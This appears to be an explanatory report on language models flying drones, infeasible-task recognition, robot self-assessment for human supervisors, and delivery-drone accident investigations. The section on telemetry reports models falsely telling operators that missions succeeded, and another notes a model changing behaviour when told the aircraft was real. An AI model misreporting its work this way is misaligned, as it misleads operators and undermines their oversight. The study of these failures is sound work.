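In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models fly simulated drones instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Their software, DroneServer, gives a model 98 tools for tasks such as taking off, flying to a point and reading the battery level. DroneServer checks every command before passing it to the autopilot.

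The main experiment used eleven configurations of models from four companies:

- OpenAI: GPT-5.2
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5
- Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and Robotics-ER 2
- xAI: Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.20 with and without step-by-step reasoning

Each flew a set of standard missions five times on each of two autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. In one mission, the operator ordered a flight to a point 50 km north, far outside the permitted zone. At 10 m/s, the outbound flight alone would take 83 minutes, much longer than a small quadcopter's battery normally lasts.

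The drone stayed inside the zone in all 110 trials. In 48 of them, the model declined in its reply and never sent the command. In the other 62, it sent the command, and DroneServer blocked it because the destination lay outside a stored boundary.

The models therefore tried to carry out an impossible order 56% of the time. This is not quite a false acceptance rate, because a model that knows a safety check exists may reasonably try a command and wait for the result. Ramos Silva and Burke also report a stricter score that gives credit only to models that made the attempt and were blocked. But without the boundary check, the models' own decisions would not have stopped those 62 flights from setting off.

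The boundary check is dependable because it compares coordinates and needs no judgement. For the same reason, it cannot determine whether the drone has enough charge to reach a destination inside the zone. For the missions it manages itself, DroneServer has a separate rule that sends the drone home at 25% charge and lands it at 10%. This rule nearly failed because of a mismatch in units. It was written for a fraction, such as 0.77, but ArduPilot's reading arrived as 77. The reading would never have fallen to the threshold of 0.25, so the drone would never have turned back. Ramos Silva and Burke found the mismatch and corrected for it.

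Another fault caused the opposite problem, false refusals. When a battery's sensor was not calibrated, one tool could substitute an invented charge of 10%, which influenced some of the models' decisions not to fly. Refusing to fly at 10% charge is sensible, so a better model would also refuse unless it had another way to check the battery.

### Long missions

On the six ordinary missions in the set, which included flying a square and returning to the launch point, the eleven configurations succeeded in 76% to 100% of trials with ArduPilot and 60% to 100% with PX4. A longer survey was much harder. The operator asked for 16 waypoints, up to about 120 m on either side of the launch point, with a pause at each and a return home at the end. Nine models had one scored trial each, and three passed. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 65%.

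A scripted program without a language model completed a different survey that lasted 37.8 minutes. The program was disconnected for four of those minutes, but the flight continued because the autopilot had the waypoints stored and DroneServer tracked progress. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that long missions need software that stores the mission's state outside the conversation with the model. The two results are not a controlled comparison, since the script also made no decisions that could go wrong, but other results in the study support the explanation.

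One of these concerns time. A language model has no clock, and DroneServer gives it no command for waiting, so it can only let time pass by making another tool call. When Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of about ten seconds, the drones hovered for 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of 110 hovers were within two seconds of the request. The error depended mainly on the model. The typical hover was 1.9 seconds with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 18.1 seconds with Claude Opus 5. A model that cannot time a hover would also struggle to notice that a leg is taking longer than planned, which was the sign of a stronger headwind in the earlier delivery example.

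Model size may matter as well. Ramos Silva and Burke also tested small models on a laptop, with one trial per mission. The two that finished the full set of tests managed a basic flight and passed the boundary test, but failed all six multi-step missions. They were similar in size to H2O Lightning but were not the models that Michelson and colleagues tested. A good score on written questions may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a small model can complete a mission.

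### Reports that telemetry contradicted

Ramos Silva and Burke judged every trial by telemetry, the stream of measurements from the drone, and recorded the model's own report separately. Of the study's 1,037 scored trials, which included tests of additional models and 27 trials with real aircraft, 123 failed. In 62 of those failures, the model reported success to the operator.

In 30 of the 62 false reports, the model repeated a false message from DroneServer. For example, the server sometimes accepted a mission and reported it complete although the drone had not flown it. The other 32 false reports originated with the models. One model wrote "MISSION COMPLETE" and, in the same message, gave a position 1,209 m from the launch point.

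The most common failure followed a technically correct but misleading message. The tool returned a success message as soon as the autopilot accepted a command to fly somewhere, before the drone had arrived. The tool's instructions included checking for arrival, but in 20 trials the models went straight on to the next command, and they reported all 20 as successes. In all 18 trials where an error was plainly visible to the model, it reported the failure honestly.

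False reports on this scale would badly distort any self-assessment that learns from past missions. Telemetry showed that 11.9% of the trials failed. An operator who relied on the models' reports would count the 62 false successes as real and calculate a failure rate of 5.9%, and a calibration check based on the same reports would not reveal the error. More than 6% of the models' success claims were false, even if they also claimed success in all 914 trials that passed.

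Ramos Silva and Burke recommend that the component that tracks the mission also report whether it is complete. For the long survey, that component would check recorded positions against the list of waypoints, so the model would not need to judge completion.

Telemetry can be wrong too. On one of the real drones, nearby electronics heated the pressure sensor that measures altitude. At takeoff, air from the propellers cooled the sensor, which made the drone appear to climb by 0.5 to 0.9 m per degree of cooling. The autopilot descended to compensate, so every altitude reading stayed steady while the drone sank. A language model that reported those readings accurately could still have been wrong about the drone's altitude.

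The real flights were short, took place in netted cages, and had a safety pilot ready to take over. In one test, models from five companies had to roll an imaginary die to choose a direction, fly 1 m that way and land. Each model eventually succeeded on both aircraft, but the ten combinations took 20 attempts. The test shows that the commands work outside a simulator, but a 1 m flight hardly tests whether a model can recognise an infeasible mission.

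Models may also behave differently when told the aircraft is real. After Ramos Silva and Burke replaced a sentence describing the drone as simulated, Claude Haiku 4.5 added a health check before takeoff that it had previously skipped. This is only one observation, but it is a reason to compare a model's decisions for simulated and real aircraft before relying on either.

### Software tasks with a missing tool

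Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, test directly whether models recognise infeasible tasks. Their tasks involve software rather than aircraft, such as making payments or changing airline bookings, and each comes with a fixed list of tools. They created the infeasible tasks in three steps:

1. Have GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 complete the original task.
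2. Identify the tools that all the successful runs used.
3. Remove those tools from the list.

For example, if one run uses a product search and a payment tool, and another uses the order history and the same payment tool, the procedure removes the payment tool. The method, FeasiGen, produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In most of the others, a remaining tool could do the removed tool's job or the request already contained the supposedly missing information.

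Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models: GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, two versions of DeepSeek-V4 and five of Qwen3.5. They told each model to check first whether the task was feasible and to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing. The table shows how often some of the models continued despite a missing tool, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Model | Continued on infeasible tasks |
|---|---|
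| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% |

Errors in the tasks do not explain GPT-5.5's result. Even if 5.3% of the tasks were feasible after all and GPT-5.5 rightly continued on all of them, it would still have continued on about 19% of the rest. It did worst on multi-stage conversations, continuing on 35.5% of the infeasible tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the largest share of the original tasks but still continued on more than half of the infeasible ones.

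Models that continued despite missing tools were sometimes still counted as answering correctly. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 such cases. In 91 of them, the model had answered without using any of the required tools, possibly because it had seen the public test data during training. A drone could not complete a physical task such as a delivery this way. It is unclear how often continuing led to a correct answer overall. The paper's counts of correctly completed infeasible tasks are identical to its counts of wrongly continued ones, for instance 223 for GPT-5.5. This would mean that every continued attempt succeeded, yet the paper also reports what the models spent on tasks that they continued and failed.

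Dividing the work between two models seemed to help considerably. One model planned the task and listed the capabilities it needed, and a second carried it out. With Qwen3.5-122B planning and GPT-OSS-120B acting, the pair continued on only 2.6% of infeasible tasks. But a pair that always stopped would have scored a perfect 0%, and Cheng and colleagues tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so how often they wrongly refuse feasible tasks is unknown.

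These percentages do not transfer directly to drones, where infeasibility is often harder to spot. A missing payment tool is visible in the list of tools, but when a headwind is too strong for a delivery, every tool is present and works, and only a calculation shows that the battery will run out. The study still suggests that an instruction to check feasibility first is not enough, because models given that instruction often continued with infeasible tasks.

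### Newer models and tests

None of the three tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. These models may well recognise more infeasible missions than their predecessors, but results from older models cannot show how many more, or how well calibrated their forecasts would be.

Some newer tests come closer to the decisions a drone has to make. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026), a model receives images from a drone's camera and must decide at every step whether to keep flying or declare the mission complete. Such a test can show directly when a model reports success too early, because there is no server message that the model might repeat.

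*Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) examines when a drone should consult a remote language model. It compares five policies in eight simulated scenarios, ranging from never consulting the model to using a learned rule to decide when to consult it. A mission counts as a clean success only if the drone ends within 1 m of its goal without a collision, a height violation or a software failure, regardless of the model's output.

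The most capable models will probably run on the ground, not on the drone, for some time. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a report on military drones, estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Until then, a drone that relies on such a model needs a working radio link when it has to decide whether to turn back.

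## Human supervisors who see the machine's confidence

A person on the ground could also make that decision, with the aircraft's self-assessment as one piece of evidence. Even an accurate self-assessment helps only if the aircraft communicates it accurately and it leads the person to a better choice. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) therefore uses separate measures for the robot's self-assessment, how it communicates the result, and how well the person understands it.

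The most direct evidence comes from three studies by the researchers behind FaMSeC, the framework of five confidence factors described earlier. None used aircraft. Two tested members of the public with simulated ground vehicles. The third used a real ground robot, but the supervisor was one of the researchers.

### Authorise or cancel

The first study, by Israelsen and colleagues, is the closest to a drone operator's decision before takeoff. In it, 255 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs supervised a simulated delivery truck pursued by a motorcycle gang. Each person saw randomly generated road maps and decided whether to authorise or cancel each delivery. A control group saw no self-assessment from the truck, while the others saw a verbal report on the expected outcome, the quality of the truck's planner, or both. Successful deliveries earned money, captures carried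 a heavy penalty, and cancellations carried a light one.

People who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, though the summary does not state how many more. They also trusted the truck slightly more. Israelsen and colleagues consider it a good sign that this increase was small, because the deliveries were difficult and a large increase would have been unjustified.

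### Sharing the driving

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed report in *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022) that a robot's self-assessment improved people's performance, their choice of when to let the robot drive, and their trust. They give detailed results for an experiment of this kind in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022).

In that experiment, 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a mostly hidden grid. Debris could throw the robot off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the task. Participants could drive, let the robot drive, or abort at any time. Each completed about eight tasks and saw a report such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal" in half of them. Some participants saw reports based on 100 simulated runs, while others saw random reports. Some robots drove competently,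 while others chose a random direction half the time.

| Comparison | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Competent or erratic driving | Task outcome | V = 0.35 |
| Simulation-based report or none | Task outcome | V = 0.22 |
| Competent or erratic driving | Trust in reliability and capability | d = 1.00 and 1.13 |
| Simulation-based report or none | Trust in reliability and capability | Not significant (p = 0.25 and 0.06) |

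Cramér's V runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The robot's driving clearly mattered more than its reports. The effect of the reports may be smaller than stated, because the paper's chi-squared value of 19.8 for 904 tasks implies a V of about 0.15, which is small by the usual convention. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several.

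Reports reduced failures, but people also aborted more tasks when they saw a report. Some of these aborted tasks were probably feasible, but the paper does not include a count. Aborting was often sensible in the game. A task was worth 5 points if the robot drove itself to the goal, 2 if the participant aborted and 0 if the robot failed, so aborting was the better choice when the robot's chance of success was below 40%. A delivery company with a 95% threshold would want its supervisors to be far more cautious.

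The study may also have underestimated the value of an accurate report. As described in the paper, the 100 simulated runs always assumed competent driving, even for robots that then drove erratically. If so, some of the supposedly informed reports gave confidence levels that were too high.

### A new report after a surprise

A report made before departure can go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir let a robot update it during the mission. The software checks once a second whether the robot's position fits the forecast, and each check takes about 3 milliseconds. If the position is too improbable, the software simulates the rest of the mission ten times and issues a new report. In simulated tests, this took 46 seconds on average. A more sensitive trigger kept the forecast more accurate but used more computing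 time, and it would also interrupt the supervisor more often.

The researchers demonstrated the method in ten runs with a real robot. They put a cardboard box in its path, the robot stopped, and its reported confidence fell to "very bad". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. Its reported confidence then rose to "very good", and the robot continued to its goal.

Israelsen and colleagues list this demonstration among studies with human participants, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the reports meant. It shows that the software can produce a timely warning, but not that other people would make better decisions with it. The researchers call for full studies with participants.

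In a later project, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people worked with a live ground robot that updated its forecasts. The researchers studied how participants divided their attention between the robot and other tasks. On the project's page, the researchers promise further details but give no results.

### From a number to "very good"

In these studies, supervisors see a phrase instead of a score. The software divides the range of possible scores into five parts and labels each one, but the cut-offs vary between studies. The table puts all the cut-offs on a scale from −1 to +1.

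| Label | 2022 experiment | 2024 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below −0.75 | Below −0.5 |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Very good | Above 0.75 | Above 0.5 |

A score of 0.6 is therefore "good" in one study and "very good" in the other.

Labels can also hide the difference that matters most to the operator. If a mission can only succeed or fail, a score above 0.5 means a chance of success above 75%, so an 80% chance and a 99% chance both count as "very good". If a completed delivery is worth 1 and a failed one means a loss of 19, the first mission has an expected loss of 3.0 and the second an expected gain of 0.8. A supervisor who sees only the label cannot tell them apart. The operator could fix this by placing a cut-off at its own acceptance threshold or by showing the probability next to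 the label.

The phrase "bad confidence" is ambiguous too. In the 2022 experiment, it meant the robot would probably fall short of what the user wanted, but a supervisor could easily take it to mean the forecast was uncertain. The two meanings call for different responses. If a drone will almost certainly run out of energy, the supervisor should cancel the flight. If nobody knows the condition of its battery, testing it may be enough.

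A single label also leaves out the reason for a poor forecast. Israelsen and colleagues give an example in which the delivery truck scores −1 because its planner has not finished finding a good route. The forecast is correct for that plan, but the delivery might be feasible with more computing time. A supervisor who saw only the outcome label would probably cancel the delivery. A second label for the planner's quality would show that the problem was the planning. This may help explain why people who saw both reports did best in the first study.

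### When the report is wrong

The random reports in the 2022 experiment show what people do when a self-assessment is worthless. Conlon and colleagues measured how much of the driving each participant left to the robot:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (robot's moves + participant's moves).

The measure of control is +1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the participant does. Across all reports, including the random ones, participants took over significantly more of the driving when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. Conlon and colleagues observed that participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate.

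These participants had little chance to notice the problem. They saw only about four tasks with reports, nobody told them that the labels might be random, and they had practised with a competent robot. Experienced supervisors might learn to discount a bad report, but they would learn slowly when failures are rare. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study with a simulated robot, suggests by its title that people also struggle to notice when a robot's reliability changes.

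The experiment does not settle whether a confident error does more harm than no report, because its statistical comparison of task outcomes left out the random reports. A hypothetical example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a supervisor receives 100 delivery requests, 90 of them feasible. The stakes are the same as before, and a refusal counts as zero.

| How the supervisor decides | Feasible missions flown | Infeasible missions flown | Total value |
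|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, no report | 80 | 4 | +4 |
| Always follows a fairly accurate report | 88 | 2 | +50 |
| Always follows a report that rates every mission "very good" | 90 | 10 | −100 |

The fairly accurate report is useful even though it is sometimes wrong. If it missed five of the ten infeasible missions instead of two, the total would fall to −7, and the supervisor would do better without the report. A false report does harm only when the supervisor follows it instead of their own judgement.

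How readily people defer to a machine depends partly on how much they trust their own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), on AI in national security decisions, describes earlier research in which people with low self-confidence relied more on AI, while very self-confident people could reject its advice unfairly. Some people also blamed themselves for poor results and kept relying on a bad system. A newly trained drone operator may therefore be more likely to accept a false report of "very good", and a veteran more likely to dismiss a justified warning.

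To measure both errors, researchers can record a person's decision before and after the advice appears. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this with people who use software that detects cyberattacks on drones. For mission decisions, the two rates would be as follows:

- When the supervisor is wrong at first and the report is right, how often does the supervisor switch?
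- When the supervisor is right at first and the report is wrong, how often does the supervisor stand firm?

Someone who always follows the report has a first rate of 100% and a second rate of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. The 2022 experiment could not measure these rates because its participants made no decision before they saw the label.

Trust questionnaires cannot replace this test. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), seven people used an AI assistant in a simulated drone mission to assess casualties. They reported a lower workload, and most of their trust ratings were between 4 and 5. These results show that they liked working with the assistant, but they might have rated a persuasive, unreliable one just as highly.

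Trust also changes with experience. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that models which treat trust as fixed leave out changes over time in both people's trust and the level of trust they require. They studied trust in the aircraft generally, not how a reported chance of success affects it.

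### Aircraft that cannot wait

The ground robot in the 2024 demonstration could stand still in front of the box until the supervisor decided what to do. A fixed-wing drone flying at 15 m/s would cover about 700 m during a 46-second reassessment, and more while the supervisor read the result. By then, the forecast would be based on an outdated position and battery charge. The 2024 simulations did not count reassessment as driving time, which would be wrong for an aircraft in flight. One remedy is to start the forecast from where the drone will be when the supervisor is likely to respond.

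The delay grows quickly if one person supervises several drones. Suppose each drone needs a decision about once every ten minutes, at random times, and each decision takes 45 seconds. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 18 seconds before the supervisor turns to a request from one of six drones. With twelve drones, the supervisor is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is almost three and a half minutes. A fixed-wing drone would fly 3 km in that time. A multirotor could hover, but if hovering took as much power as cruising, the small delivery drone from the first section would use about 10 Wh, its entire emergency reserve.

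Software can help by ranking the requests. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes simulated searches in which an agent rated the drones' alerts and notified the operator when a drone was not making progress. Ranking drones by their own reported confidence, least confident first, would be riskier, because a drone that wrongly reported high confidence would go to the bottom of the list, where the supervisor might never check it. To catch that drone, the supervisor would need an independent sign of trouble, such as a gap between its expected and measured position, or would have to occasionally check drones that report no problem.

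### Who should be able to refuse

The main argument for leaving the decision to a person is that people can know things the aircraft's software does not account for. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that an autonomous system can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. A supervisor may know that another drone has just returned with ice on its propellers, or how much the mission matters. A drone that correctly calculates a 60% chance of success should stay on the ground if its cargo is a replaceable parcel, but perhaps not if it is urgently needed medicine.

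On the other hand, the aircraft may have information that the supervisor lacks. Conlon and colleagues describe a robot that has a clear picture of nearby dangers but too little bandwidth to send all of it to the operator. An aircraft that can refuse a task by itself is also protected if the radio link fails or its supervisor is busy. *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)*, a Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute project page on robot teams, lists requirements for effective delegation, including the ability to estimate whether a task is feasible and give a reason for accepting or refusing it. The reason matters because a supervisor can check a message such as "trip needs 89 Wh, battery holds 80 Wh", but can only accept or overrule a message such as "very bad".

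There is a good case for letting either the drone or the supervisor refuse a delivery. In the example with 100 requests, suppose the supervisor judges each mission without seeing the fairly accurate report, and the drone flies only if both approve. If their errors are independent, the drone flies about 78 feasible missions and on average 0.8 infeasible ones, for a total of +63, compared with +4 for the supervisor's judgement alone and +50 for the report alone. But if the supervisor sees the report first and follows it, the supervisor no longer provides a second check, and the total falls to +50. An operator could prevent this by having the supervisor record a decision before seeing the report.

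The same rule does badly for rescues. If a success is worth 19 and a failure loses 1, requiring both approvals gives a total of about 1,485, against 1,700 for flying every mission. Unnecessary refusals are now the worse error, so a supervisor should be able to overrule the aircraft's refusal when only the aircraft is at risk.

In flight, the aircraft needs the authority to turn back without waiting for the supervisor's answer, because if it waits too long it may no longer be able to get home. If the supervisor disagrees, the aircraft can often turn round again, though it will have used some extra energy. Before takeoff, a delay usually does little harm, so a person has more time to review a refusal to fly.

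When a supervisor overrules a refusal and sends the drone anyway, the operator learns whether the refusal was justified. Supervisors will tend to overrule the refusals that look most doubtful, so an operator who counted only these flights would overestimate how often the drone refuses wrongly. To get a fair estimate, the operator would also have to fly a random sample of refused missions, over empty ground and with a drone it can afford to lose.

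## Accidents in which delivery drones misjudged their situation

Most of the self-assessments described so far have run only in simulation, on ground robots or on short test flights. Accident investigations cover larger aircraft flown outdoors and reconstruct individual wrong decisions in detail. Several concern the MK30, a six-propeller drone that Amazon's Prime Air service uses to deliver parcels of up to 5 pounds (2.3 kg). According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, it takes off vertically, cruises like an aeroplane and drops parcels from about 4 m.

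No calculated probability of success appears in the published accounts of these flights. The accidents are therefore evidence about the software's simpler judgements of whether to accept a mission, whether to continue it, and what state the aircraft is in.

### Two drones that switched off in the air

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025) describes two crashes on 16 December 2024, when Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. The article draws on Bloomberg reporters' review of documents on the tests from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents. One MK30 drone dropped its parcel at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. At a height of 66 m, the software cut power to all six propellers, and the drone fell to the ground. Four minutes later, the same happened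 to a second MK30 at 56 m.

Faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures the distance to the ground with laser pulses, led the software to register a landing. It then stopped the propellers, as it should on the ground. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the crashes, lists the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. The decision to stop the propellers looks like a fixed rule applied to a false input, and none of these accounts mentions a learned model in that decision.

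Accounts differ on what disturbed the lidar. Bloomberg describes light rain and reports that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain, which DroneDJ (2025) attributes to increased lidar sensitivity. But FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The RecallCheck copy lists visual flying conditions, but light rain can fall in good visibility. A rule against flying in rain would have kept both drones on the ground if rain was the trigger, but otherwise no weather check before takeoff would have helped.

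As a backup, the MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two metal prongs under it, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in when the aircraft landed. One of Bloomberg's sources said the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The company called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found other ways to do what the switches did and now used several sensor inputs to stop a single bad lidar reading from causing an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025.

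The software's estimate of the aircraft's own state was wrong. A self-assessment based on the same altitude estimate would not have helped. With the parcel dropped and the drone apparently on its pad, it would have put the chance of completing the mission near 100% just before the fall.

The software could still have detected the error with the same sensors by comparing successive readings. Even in free fall, a drone takes 3.7 seconds to drop 66 m, so an altitude reading that falls to zero faster than that must be wrong. A false reading that fell at normal landing speed would pass this test. To catch that error, the software could reduce thrust slightly and check whether the aircraft starts to sink, which a drone on the ground cannot do.

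### Sensors and backups that fail together

Squat switches do not prevent such accidents if the software combines sensor readings badly. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes the 2019 crash of an uncrewed prototype air taxi from Aurora Flight Sciences in Manassas, Virginia. Engineers decided to end the flight after noticing data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds, and the pilot commanded an automatic landing. Vibration then exceeded the limit that the software used to recognise the jolt of a landing, so the software set the motors to idle and the aircraft fell onto the runway.

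This aircraft had squat switches, but its software could register a landing from either the switches or a jolt alone. The software did not use the aircraft's radar altimeter for this decision. Engineers had based the jolt limit on earlier vibration measurements, and vibration on the accident flight exceeded that limit. A fixed rule can thus fail outside the conditions for which engineers set it, much as a learned model can fail on inputs unlike its training data.

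Suppose each of three sensors has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely indicating a landing during a flight, and that any such errors would happen at the same moment.

| Rule for registering a landing | Chance of a false landing per flight |
|---|---|
| One sensor decides | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors is enough | about 1 in 500 |
| Two of three must agree | about 1 in 330,000 |

The last figure holds only if the sensors fail independently. If mud jams both squat switches in one flight out of 10,000, the two switches outvote a correct lidar, and the chance of falsely detecting a landing rises to about 1 in 9,700. Extra sensors therefore help most when they work on different principles. However, if more sensors must agree, the propellers may keep turning after a real landing. That matters for a drone like the MK27, which Amazon designed to be able to land in customers' gardens.

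The backup can also share a fault with the system it is meant to replace. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) investigated the crash of a Phoenix Wings Orca that was approaching a landing site beside a hospital in Coventry. A second pilot's controller had been in the "disarm" position since before takeoff. When the aircraft came within range, a software bug allowed the controller to cut the motors in flight. The same event disabled the emergency parachute, and the aircraft fell from 60 m into a wood. CHIRP, a UK safety reporting programme, notes that the wood was open to the public and about 250 m from an outdoor activity centre. A rule to ignore the disarm command above a certain height might have prevented the crash, but only if the height reading was accurate.

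In another British case, described in the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), a drone crossed its permitted boundary after a fault in its navigation module. The module contained both the visual navigation and the logic for switching to alternatives such as satellite positioning, so the fault also blocked the switch. A run-time monitor would have the same problem if it ran inside the component it monitored.

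### A crane that went up after the morning check

Two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The timeline below combines two records from NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records: *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) for the first drone and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) for the second.

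| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site 2 km from Amazon's delivery centre |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews make their morning rooftop scan and find no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:41 | The second drone begins its flight checks |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data end about 46 m west of the crane |
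| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends about 49 m east of the crane |

Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane erected after the first scan could go undetected for hours. The planned route was about 61 m above the ground. The crane operator reported that the top of the crane was at 60 m and that the drones hit it at 46 to 50 m. These figures conflict with the first drone's last recorded height of 61 m. Even if Amazon had known the crane's height, the route would have passed a check that had no safety margin.

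The records do not show whether the drones' sensors detected the crane. FLYING reports that when the MK30 meets an unexpected obstacle, it can switch to vertical flight, scan for a clear spot and land. But the first drone was still at its planned height when its data stopped. At 67 mph (30 m/s), the MK30's flying speed according to Bloomberg, it would have reached the crane a second and a half later. The second drone dropped from 61 m to about 18 m in its last four seconds. It was flying east and its final position was beyond the crane, so much of that drop probably happened after the collision.

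The first drone failed at acceptance because the route check was out of date, and at continuation because nothing stopped the flight in time. The aircraft's estimate of its own state was apparently sound, and battery forecasts and propeller monitors would have found nothing wrong. Simulated flights on a map without the crane would all have passed safely through its location, however many were run.

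Allowing for the age of the scan might not have prevented the first flight either. Suppose a new obstacle appears on a route once every 1,000 hours. The chance that one had appeared in the 2 hours and 51 minutes since the scan would be about 0.3%, so the flight would pass even a 99% acceptance threshold. The drone needed a camera or another sensor that could detect the crane early enough, or a report from someone at the site.

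The second flight was easier to prevent. Its flight checks had begun before the first collision, but it left more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended. If even one in ten sudden losses of contact comes from a hazard that would also bring down the next drone on the route, the second drone's chance of success was at most 90%. That is below the 95% threshold used earlier, so the drone should have refused the flight. A rule that suspends a route when a drone disappears on it could have prevented the flight without a better sensor. The NTSB did not explain in its narrative why the second drone still departed.

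Shepardson (2025) reported in the Reuters article *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crashes and planned to resume them a day later. According to *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, the company's review found no system faults, and Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions. If that finding is right, the drones worked as designed, but their design did not account for this situation. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted by FLYING, also saw two crashes into the same obstacle as a sign of a systemic problem. The NTSB's factual reports do not state a probable cause.

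A later accident with a published cause also involved a wrong map. In NTSB Reports' *March 17, 2026 · Pyka Pelican Cargo · N136ZP* (2026), a fixed-wing cargo drone on a test flight in West Virginia hit a tree and then a power line while landing itself. Staff had measured the nearby treetops at 14 m above the runway, but the planning software treated this figure as the trees' height above the ground they stood on. That ground was lower than the runway, so the software placed the treetops too low by that difference. Staff had also missed one tree that was about 5 m taller than the rest.

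The crew had made several passes to check the approach and posted an observer beside the tallest obstacle they knew of. The pilot then proceeded with the automatic landing. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was an incorrect obstacle height, and noted that the aircraft had no lidar or similar sensor, which could have detected the tree and triggered an abort. Any self-assessment based only on the stored heights would have made the same mistake.

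### Stopping can go wrong too

To abort a flight safely, a drone must also judge where to land. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 test at Pendleton in which Amazon tried to challenge the MK30's emergency landing function by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30. The test ended in a collision that badly damaged the aircraft. In November 2025, another MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, and nobody was hurt. Its decision to stop the flight after the impact seems to have been sound.

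A larger example is a light show in Melbourne in July 2023, although its drones carried no parcels. DroneXL (2025) reports that 427 of the 500 drones fell into the harbour, in wind that at times reached double their 8 m/s limit. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) *No trigger in key operational documents to use weather drone* points out that the operator's procedures did not prompt the crew to test the wind with a single drone first. After takeoff, the pilot noticed that drones were out of position and the control computer showed errors. The swarm still automatically started moving towards the show area, according to ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. Australian Aviation's *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River* reports that the control software could not alert the pilot to excessive wind. Two fixed rules, one for wind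 and one for drones out of position, could have held the swarm back without any learned model.

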